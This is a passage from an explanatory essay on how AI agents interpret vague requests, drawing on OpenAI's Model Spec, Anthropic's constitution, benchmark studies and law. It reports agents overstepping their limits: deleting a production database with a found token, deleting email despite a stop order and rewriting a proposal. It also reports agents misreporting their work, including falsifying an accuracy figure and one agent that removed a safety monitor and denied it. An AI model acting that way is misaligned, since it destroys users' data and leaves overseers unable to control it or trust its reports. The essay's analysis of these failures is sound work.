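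- Guideline: weaker defaults that context can change. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

Text that a tool returns has no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. If the invitation to the meeting with Sam contains a line telling software to forward the guest list to an outside address, the agent should ignore that line. The developer's instructions also limit the user's, so if the developer has told the agent to write only to colleagues, the user's "everyone" cannot include a client.

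Later instructions replace earlier ones at the same level when they conflict. When the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to assume the earlier context still applies if that is plausible. A 9 a.m. instruction not to email clients should therefore still apply at noon if it is still in the prompt.

Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version, though OpenAI added that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly.

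### Filling gaps and agreeing on a scope

OpenAI asks models to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request. When the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings, or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. The 2025 text adds that agents should err on the side of caution and minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. The model should also avoid trivial questions and assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", which in effect gives it a prior to use when it has no better information about the user.

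However, the model may not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if a user describes a difficult situation with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own.

For longer tasks, the 2025 version requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. It covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data accessed) and when the agent must pause for approval. A product's design can set the scope, as when a programmer switches on an option that applies code changes automatically. Otherwise the agent can negotiate it with the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London and writes "Go ahead and book everything". The model still replies with a plan first, which includes non-stop flights, three hotel nights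 and a total budget of $4,000. The user had mentioned neither non-stop flights nor a budget, so the plan lets her correct the model's guesses before it books anything.

OpenAI wants a record of each scope, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the end time. After that time, the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents must keep to the same scope. The agent may not go beyond it even when that seems to be in the user's best interest, and must ask for a wider one instead. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that the user has to approve trivial steps, because she may start approving everything automatically. Roesner and colleagues made the same objection to permission prompts on phones.

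### Side effects, and when to ask

Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects small and avoid what the 2025 text calls "bad surprises", meaning lasting harm from actions the user may not have intended. OpenAI's list of side effects includes sending emails, deleting files, spending money and widening access to data. The agent should prefer steps it can reverse itself over steps the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a dry run.

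In one OpenAI example, this caution extends even to an explicit instruction. A user asks the model to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved reply, the model offers to archive the emails instead and to show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. OpenAI marks a reply that starts the work immediately as a violation.

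The model should also lean towards asking before any costly action in three situations:

- the instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want;
- she may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not";
- the origin of the instruction is unclear. She may, for example, have pasted text from a web page without reading it closely.

In October 2026, OpenAI moved the section on side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A related root-level rule in the new version requires the model to treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

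The new version also has a subsection on context, including memories of earlier conversations. In one of its examples, described in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026), a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. She has told it in another conversation that she is pregnant, and the message must not reveal this. Similarly, if an agent told to "let everyone know" identifies the right meeting from the user's remark about a dentist's appointment, it shouldn't mention the appointment in the email.

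### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) covers many of the same topics in a different style. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and several Claude models contributed. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

The constitution distinguishes several things a person wants from a request. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the person asks for, and final goals are the reasons behind them. Background desiderata are standards an answer should meet that the person would probably never think to state. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. That person presumably also wants the program to stay in the same programming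 language.

Anthropic tells Claude to read a user's immediate request neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. A user who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

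Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Anthropic asks Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question while it continues other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. But Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone, and a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

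### The two documents and the meeting with Sam

Under either document, an agent asked to "cancel my meeting with Sam tomorrow and let everyone know" should check the calendar before it asks the user anything. If there is one meeting with one Sam, asking which meeting the user means would be the kind of trivial question OpenAI discourages. If there are two possible meetings and nothing in the context favours either, the agent should ask.

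In Anthropic's categories, the user's immediate desire is to have tomorrow's meeting cancelled and the guests told. Her final goal may be to free up an hour, or to avoid meeting before some figures are ready. The background standards probably include a polite message in her usual tone. Removing the event only from her own calendar would be too literal, because five colleagues might still turn up. Moving the meeting to Thursday would be too liberal, even if it looks sensible, and would break OpenAI's rule against pursuing unstated goals. The agent could instead mention that Thursday is free.

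The two documents might lead to different behaviour when an instruction is fairly clear but the action affects other people. An agent that imitated the London and newsletter replies in OpenAI's examples would show its plan first, writing something like "I'll cancel Wednesday's budget review, this date only, and email all six guests. OK?" An agent following the constitution would weigh whether the cancellation is destructive enough to justify interrupting the user. It might well cancel a single date and report what it did, since the user can restore the event, but it should stop before deleting the series.

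This difference is easy to exaggerate, because OpenAI also says confirming every step would be impractical. A calendar product whose users had agreed to automatic cancellations would already have the required scope. The 2026 change also matters, because a user who writes "don't check with me, just do it" has explicitly waived some of the caution.

Neither document gives a number for how sure the agent must be. In the earlier calculation, the colleague's meeting had a probability of 0.90. OpenAI's instruction to minimise expected irreversible harm implies multiplying the remaining 0.10 by the harm of cancelling on the client, which the agent has to estimate itself. It must also decide whether "everyone" covers a guest who declined, and whether a question about that guest is trivial.

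### Written rules or trained judgement

In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI defends writing so much down partly on grounds of accountability, arguing that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. Rules also help because a model rarely has full details of a user's situation or information about the safeguards outside it. A written rule replaces many separate judgement calls, so similar requests are handled more consistently.

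OpenAI accepts that a more intelligent model would need fewer rules of some kinds. It once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and models now learn to do this in training without the advice. But the company argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade off competing values, and that a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe" would leave all those decisions to the model. This seems right for the request about Sam. A more intelligent agent would find the meeting more reliably, but that wouldn't enable it to work out how much a colleague should be inconvenienced to save the user a few seconds.

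The drawback of rules is that their writers cannot foresee every case. If an agent must always confirm before it deletes an event with guests, an auditor can check the log to see whether it asked. But the agent will also ask needlessly about an event that the user created by accident a minute ago. Examples can make up for some of this if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

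Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and train judgement, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes behaviour. It grants that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but argues that a model trained to follow a rule even where it makes no sense may learn something broader and worse. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the person, it might come to put protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs. An agent trained to ask for confirmation at every step could similarly learn that the purpose of asking is to shift blame to the user.

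Judgement is harder to check from outside. When an agent cancels without asking, an observer can't easily tell whether it weighed the consequences and found them small, or never considered them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* raises a more serious version of this worry. If a system only follows instructions, developers can treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign, but they lose that sign if they give it complicated goals, because those goals may require it to refuse.

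In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic both combine rules with judgement. OpenAI's guidance on side effects is a list of considerations for the model to balance, and OpenAI concedes that explicit rules will not capture everything that matters. It expects trust to depend increasingly on broader skills, such as respecting the agreed scope and keeping track of intent over time. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the 2026 revision, if anything, widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. For cancellations and emails, a few checkable rules about irreversible steps, with judgement for everything else, seem better than rules or judgement alone.

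### Whether models follow the documents

OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 and October 2026 that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. The other causes are harder to remove. Training can mistakenly teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For instance, an agent that learned to ask before deleting files might not ask before deleting calendar events.

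To measure the gap, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI, which is grading its own models against its own rules, reports that compliance has improved broadly over time. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. The test's breadth helps find neglected sections, but a handful of examples per statement cannot establish how often an agent would delete a whole series by mistake.

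*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, notes that significant gaps remain despite the developers' promises. One of its examples is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it caused the model to flatter users.

The experiments on incomplete instructions bear on the guidance about asking, although they were not designed to test either document. In the block-building study by Bila and colleagues, GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of Literal Lisa, the speaker whose omissions were often misleading. Taking the obvious reading of her incomplete instructions would lose 3.3 points on average, while asking first and then building correctly would gain 5. A model that stated its assumptions and asked "as appropriate" should have asked her more often once her habits became clear. Sadi and colleagues found that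 five open models rarely mentioned their assumptions, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had trained those models to follow its document.

Agents also break the rules on reporting what they have done. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. False reports matter for small tasks too, because users often rely on the agent's closing message to learn what changed. If an agent deleted every Wednesday meeting but reported cancelling only one, the user would have no reason to check the trash before the 30 days ran out.

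## Which thing is meant and how much was asked for

Before it acts, an agent has to work out which object each phrase in the request refers to and how much the user asked for. It can get either one wrong separately. For example, it might cancel tomorrow's meeting with the wrong Sam, or it might find the right meeting but delete it for every Wednesday when the user wanted to cancel only one.

### From a phrase to one object

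Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, use the word "binding" for the step from a phrase to its referent. A binding failure occurs when an agent picks the correct tool but applies it to the wrong object. They break the process down roughly as follows:

1. Find the phrases that stand for particular things, such as "my meeting with Sam" and "everyone".
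2. For each phrase, collect candidates from the calendar, the inbox or the file system. The search should be generous, because the agent can't choose an object that the search missed.
3. Score each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the phrase, using clues such as its name, date, owner and recent use, and pick the highest.
4. Put that object's identifier in the tool call.

A request goes wrong if the agent misidentifies even one of the things it refers to. If a request refers to three things and the agent identifies each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 14% of such requests will go wrong.

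An agent may not separate these steps. It can search, read the results and write an identifier directly into its next tool call, in which case the user never learns which other candidates it could have chosen.

The clues can also point to different objects. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "delete the old one" in a folder with three backups. She could mean the backup with the earliest date, the one a newer version replaced, or the one she mentioned a minute ago. Similarly, "my job" could be a build job she started, one a colleague assigned to her, or the one running on her machine. The agent may choose a different object depending on whether it goes by name, by date or by how recently the user mentioned something, and each choice would look reasonable.

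Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking to measure how often agents choose wrongly. They tested five models, including Claude Opus and Llama 3.3. The agents never used the wrong tool, but under the four methods that required them to act, they acted on the wrong object in 24% to 26% of runs. Some of these errors were unavoidable because a few tasks had no single correct object and the agent couldn't ask.

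The calendar tasks that depended on dates had a correct answer, and agents missed it in 90% to 100% of runs. Typically, they rescheduled an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch event. They made no mistakes with document versions or similar customer accounts. The calendar result comes from only a handful of tasks, so it shows that dates can cause errors but can't establish how often. When the researchers let agents hold back unless one candidate was clearly ahead, agents stopped acting on the wrong object, but the share of completed tasks fell from about 75% to 32%.

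An agent can choose the wrong item even when the user gives its exact name. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, describes one that opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling to the post the user had named. Another picked the wrong video from a personalised list even though the right one was on the screen.

Deciding too early what a word refers to can also make a mistake hard to find later. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for a personal agent's memory, gives the example of someone who calls both their mother and their mother-in-law "mom". If the software links each "mom" to one person as soon as it appears, nobody can later tell the wrong links from the right ones. The design keeps both candidates until there is enough evidence to choose between them. A bank transfer with the memo "mom living expenses" isn't enough, because either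 woman might receive one.

One binding can also depend on another. In the request about Sam, the agent will probably take "everyone" to mean the guests of whichever meeting it chose. The earlier calculation left a 10% chance that the colleague's meeting was the wrong one, in which case the agent would also write to the wrong people.

### How far the request reaches

After finding the right meeting, the agent still has to decide whether to cancel one occurrence or the whole series. If the user had written "Cancel my meeting with Sam, who is leaving the company" instead of mentioning tomorrow, she would probably have meant the whole series.

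As with the calendar tools, a default setting can fill in what the request leaves out. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a GPT-4.1 agent that was asked to share a user's notes with someone she did not know well. The request did not specify an access level, and the agent left the setting on "Full Access".

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the user asked for an action. "Can we fix this?", typed under an error message, could be a question about whether a fix is possible or an order to make one. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of how well models understand indirect questions, points out that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request both indoors and outdoors, while "Don't you feel cold?" can be a criticism or a prompt to do something, depending on the situation. If an agent answers the question when the user wanted the fix, she has to send one more message, but if it edits her files when she only wanted an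 opinion, she has to find out what it changed and may have to undo it.

People also spell out less of what they want than they used to. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) classified 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared conversations. Among requests for a task, the share that did not name the action rose from 37% to 52%. Some users, for example, only pasted in text or code. Follow-up messages such as "Continue" account for part of the rise, but the share also rose among first messages, from 32% to 45%.

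Task requests phrased as questions, such as "Can you translate this song?", became rarer. In the 2025 sample, questions that sought information outnumbered them by about six to one. If people write to agents similarly, an agent that treats every question as an order will usually be wrong. But people who share chats may not be typical. A preliminary sample of prompts from a forum about prompting also showed the opposite trend, towards more explicit requests.

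Some objects exist in several copies, and it may be unclear which ones a request covers. A programmer's branch, a separate line of work on a program, often has one copy on her computer and another on a server she shares with colleagues. "Delete the old branch" could refer to either copy. Deleting hers tidies her machine, but deleting the shared one could remove work a colleague still needs.

The agent also has to judge where the task ends. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received the same request to tidy up. Each left a different set of files in place, and three destroyed an old settings file. The paper uses "overeager" for this kind of overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the user authorised on a harmless task it could have completed within those limits.

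A user can prevent some of this by stating the limits, though most people who ask for a tidy-up don't. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 such scenarios. Claude Code never overreached when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it overreached in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. The survey takes this as a sign that the agent was responding to a sentence about scope instead of working out the limits from the task. However, the sentence may also have contained information that the agent had no other way to get.

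*SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks, across 20 combinations of agent and model. In one example, all four combinations shown leaked a live system's passwords or keys when asked to migrate data. The scenarios were designed to draw out overreach, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

A loosely stated goal can lead an agent to do far more than the user intended. In another case from *Just Do It!?*, a user wanted an agent running GPT-5 to ensure that a proposal would be accepted. The agent deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. The user presumably wanted improvements such as better grammar.

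### An experiment with 2,208 instructions

These examples show what can go wrong, but they don't separate the effect of a vague request from the difficulty of the task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark designed to do that. It has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each family draws on a known security flaw, the documented behaviour of a tool or a documented incident, such as GitLab's accidental deletion of its database in 2017.

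For each family, Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and produced 31 variants by swapping phrases, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wording varies along three axes:

- Clarity of intent, with four levels. The clearest names the action in full. The others remove context and add hints that the system is live.
- Certainty of target, with four levels. These range from a complete, unique name to phrases such as "the old one", which fit several objects.
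- Blast radius, with two levels. The instruction places the action either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

Within a family, the files, the tools and the one correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording or from chance.

Each agent worked in an isolated container, and no person approved its commands. It used the real version of lighter programs, such as Git, and imitations of services too heavy to run there. Afterwards, a program compared the state of the system before and after the run and checked for three outcomes:

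- Safe Success: the agent carried out the intended action on the intended object and did nothing beyond it.
- Wrong Target: it acted on a different object, for example one that belonged to someone else.
- OverScope: it did more than the task required, for example by using a broader or more destructive command than necessary or by reaching into another owner's area.

Ji and colleagues call a run an overstep if it is Wrong Target, OverScope or both. In the calendar example, cancelling the client's meeting would be Wrong Target, and deleting the colleague's whole series would be OverScope.

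Vague targets caused by far the most damage. The table compares the two ends of each axis, counting only runs in which the agent acted.

| Wording | Safe Success | Wrong Target | OverScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: exact name | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target: vaguest phrase | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent: clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent: vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Blast radius: contained | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
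| Blast radius: shared or live | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

The design guarantees some of the drop in the first two rows, because when a phrase fits several objects equally well, an agent that acts without asking can only be right by luck. More worryingly, agents usually acted anyway, in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest phrase compared with 70.9% with an exact name. According to the logs, they inferred a plausible object from their surroundings and went ahead.

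Vague intent did less harm, apparently because an agent that knows exactly which object the user means can often work out what the user wants done with it. But even when the instruction gave an exact name, agents went beyond the task in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

Blast radius made almost no difference to whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. A careful person would presumably hesitate more in the second case. However, the comparison has only two levels, and only the wording of the instruction changed. An agent that inspected the system would have found the same files and services in both cases, which may partly explain the similar rates.

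### How often agents acted, overstepped and asked

Ji and colleagues tested three models in OpenCode, an open harness, and retested two of them, each in its own developer's harness. In the next table, the column for acted runs is the sum of Safe Success and oversteps.

| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped (all runs) | Overstepped (acted runs) | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
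| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.1% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract reports oversteps in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, instructions from this set led to an overstep 27.0% to 46.3% of the time. The higher range is more useful to a user deciding how far to trust an action that an agent has already taken.

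Four of the five combinations overstepped in almost the same share of the runs where they acted, so they differed mainly in how often they acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of Safe Success (36.8% of all runs) and the highest rate of oversteps, and it would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

When agents didn't act, they rarely refused outright (in at most 2.5% of runs). They mostly asked a question or stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run. Which of these they did depended heavily on the model, and also on the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never did. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask the user a question, but they didn't test this.

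Codex-5.1-mini asked more often in Codex than in OpenCode, but it also overstepped in a larger share of the runs in which it acted (67.8% compared with 56.0%). A user therefore can't assume that an agent that often asks has good reason to be sure when it acts without asking.

Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but vaguer intent had a less regular effect. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, while a vague intent gives it nothing so concrete to ask about. Mentioning a shared or live system raised Haiku's rate only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

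A language model classified the runs in which the agent took no action as questions, refusals or other stops, so the figures for these categories are less certain than those for actions. A person who classified 100 of these runs without seeing the model's answers agreed with it on 85 and found seven unclear.

### Why some systems are harder to keep within bounds

The type of object also affected how often agents did too much. Seven of the nine kinds of system in the benchmark mostly involve separate objects, such as a branch, a ticket or a stored file. Across these seven, the share of runs that were OverScope ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. The other two are shared systems that keep software running. Their OverScope rates were 59.8% for deploying software and directing traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, and Safe Success fell to 16.6% and 12.6% respectively.

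A change to a shared system can affect much more than the object the user named. Suppose someone asks an agent to silence a known alert from a test machine. If the agent edits the rule that produces alerts for all machines, it silences the others too. The agent identified the right alert but did more than the user asked. Likewise, changing the shared entry for a calendar series affects every date. The 77.2% figure is the less certain of the two. Ji and colleagues caution that it comes from only three task families, although their list of tasks shows seven.

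Other limits apply to the whole experiment. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, and all three have stronger successors or siblings. Each task has one permitted action, so an agent that found a sensible alternative could still fail. The instructions were made by swapping phrases and may not resemble what people write. A colleague in a real company would also know things about "the old one" that the test containers don't include. Ji and colleagues present the rates as a stress test of agents working without supervision rather than a forecast of accidents.

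### Stronger models

Two later studies used stronger models, although neither repeated this experiment. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses. They took 48 tasks and made parts of the instructions ambiguous or left them out. For example, they replaced a request for an exact count of the lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary, and an instruction to use the authoritative sales data with a reference to the available sources.

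Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions. Success fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and to 12.5% when it was missing. It fell to 27.8% when the instructions were ambiguous about the inputs, such as which data source to use, and to 19.4% when they left them out. Unclear inputs also made runs longer, probably because agents spent time finding and comparing possible sources.

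Some of these failures were agents that rightly stopped to ask, which counted as unsuccessful because nobody answered their questions. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had received a complete answer, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal and from 25.0% to 31.6% with an ambiguous one. Both estimates are still far below 76.5%, largely because most agents didn't ask.

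Models that did better on clear tasks did not necessarily do better on unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions but ranked fourth and fifth out of five when information was missing or ambiguous. The second ranking uses an average that also includes tasks with unclear rules about what the agent may do, so it doesn't only measure how well models work out which thing is meant and how much was asked for.

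The harness again affected how often agents asked. In one called NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The average rate varied more between harnesses than between models, whereas Ji and colleagues considered asking mainly a property of the model. The studies could disagree because they tested different systems. NullClaw produced most of the variation between harnesses here, while Ji and colleagues included one model that asked often and another that hardly asked at all. Both studies found that the same model can ask at quite different rates in different harnesses.

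*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that receive video from a user's smart glasses and shop or search on simulated websites on the user's behalf. A user might hold up a product and ask for "one like this". In 28 tasks, the request fitted several things in view. GPT-6.1 Terra, the best of the six models in the main comparison, ended with the right item in 23 of them. When the researchers described the target in words instead, it got all 28 right. Kimi K2.6, an open model, got 11 right with the original requests and 26 with the descriptions.

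The agents had the most trouble with references to an object's position, and even GPT-6.1 Terra got only nine of 12 right. A stronger model seems to resolve vague references more often, though there were only 28 tasks. The agents could ask a question and receive a helpful answer, but the score depended only on the website's final state, so the results don't show how often the stronger model was guessing.

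The same study tested what happens when the user changes her mind. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 73.5% of 98 tasks when the new request arrived while it was still working and on 53.1% when it had already finished. In most of the tasks that accounted for the difference, it found the new item but left the old one selected. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the rates were 89.8% and 81.6%. Users often want more from a correction than they state. If the user writes "No, the other Sam" after the agent has cancelled a meeting, she presumably wants it to restore that meeting and cancel the one with the other Sam.

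### Two deletions

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found mismatched login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command, and the production database was gone within nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

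When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The agent wrote this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The main facts are better supported, because Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine, deleted a production volume and had no instruction to delete a database. Crane had to restore a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered the data. Railway has also changed its programming interface so that users can undo a deletion for 48 hours.

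Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case in which the instruction did not enforce the intended scope. The agent also seems to have made a binding mistake, taking a production volume for a staging one, and it extended a routine task to include a deletion. A more precise request might not have helped, because the agent was already working in staging and the user had no reason to mention a volume. Checking what the volume was attached to would have exposed the mistake, just as checking the server's name would have for the GitLab engineer. PocketOS wasn't using a weak model. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes its combination of Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6 as effectively an industry standard.

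In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a smaller accident with a newer model (*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). A developer had asked Claude Opus 5 to back up their system. The agent was using a Unix-style command line on Windows, which shows C:\Users as /c/Users. It seems to have expected the Windows form. When it saw /c/Users instead, it mistook the developer's profile folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place, deleted the folder with everything in it, and replied, "Sorry, typo."

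In this case, two names referred to the same folder, but the agent apparently took them for different folders. Before deleting the supposed backup, it could have listed the contents and seen the developer's own files. The account comes from a single Reddit post. The developer wrote that the agent had erased the "entire drive", but the command named only the profile folder.

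## What the agent is allowed to do

Once an agent has found the right meeting and settled on a single date, it still needs the user's permission to cancel the meeting, which access to her calendar doesn't provide. She has usually authorised much less than that access makes possible, and she conveys most of her authorisation in the same sentence as the task.

A user who wants help sorting her email has to give the agent access to her inbox, and that access may also let the agent delete or send messages, which she hasn't asked it to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with an invented user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional emails. Emily checks her mailbox and finds she has lost nothing important.

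Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, because Emily asked for suggestions and kept the decision for herself. An agent that makes such decisions for her weakens her control over it and her trust in it, and at work she may have to answer for what it did. The agent didn't know that she would have approved every deletion, and she found out only by going through the mailbox, which is the work she wanted help with.

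### Summer Yue's inbox

Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

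The agent started deleting her email. Simon Willison, a software developer, reposted her explanation with a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and one of its notes to itself read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

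Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called moving from a small test inbox to the full one a "rookie mistake". The accounts by Ahmed, The Daily Star and Krebs on Security (2026) all rely on her own posts, so they don't independently confirm her explanation. It is plausible, though, because Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose early instructions in the same way.

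If she is right, the agent could still access the mailbox but no longer had the limit on that access, which existed only as a sentence in the conversation. Weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger a summary. A harness that blocked deletions until she approved them would not have depended on the summary.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It reports minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

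### Rules in code and permission in a sentence

Ordinary software controls access with rules that code can check. In role-based access control, an administrator gives each person a role, such as "editor" or "payroll clerk", and gives each role a list of permitted actions. When someone tries to open a salary file, the program opens it only if their role permits that. Attribute-based systems check properties of the person, the object and the situation. A hospital might let a nurse open a patient's record only if the patient is on her ward and she is on shift. Google Calendar applies a simple rule of this kind when it hides the options for a whole series of events from invited guests.

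Access-control rules give the same result every time, and an administrator can inspect them in advance. But they cover what an account may do, and the user wants only a small part of that done on any given day. The calendar program treats a deletion by the agent as a deletion by the user, so the permission check succeeds whether or not she asked for it. No administrator would write a role for "may cancel tomorrow's meeting with Sam and email the people affected". That permission lasts only from when the user types her request until the agent has carried it out.

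A sentence can fit a permission to the task much more closely than a role can. But the agent has to interpret the sentence, and if the agent misreads it, the access rules may not stop the agent. In the PocketOS case, Railway's systems accepted a token the agent had found, although nobody had told the agent it could use that token.

### What an agent may infer under agency law

People also give each other tasks in loose language, and courts have long had to decide what an assistant, a broker or a lawyer may do under such instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules in the United States. A Restatement summarises the law that judges have developed, and courts often follow it even though it isn't a statute. In its terms, the principal is the person who gives the task, and the agent is someone who agrees to act on her behalf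 and under her control.

This definition covers only persons, so Claude is not an agent in the legal sense and owes the user no legal duties. The rules are still a useful standard for what an AI agent may infer from an instruction, and Zhang and colleagues base their idea of authorisation on them.

An agent has actual authority for an action if, when taking it, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done. The belief must rest on what the principal has said or done. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free law textbook, divides actual authority into two kinds:

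- Express authority covers what the principal directly told the agent to do.
- Implied authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to that.

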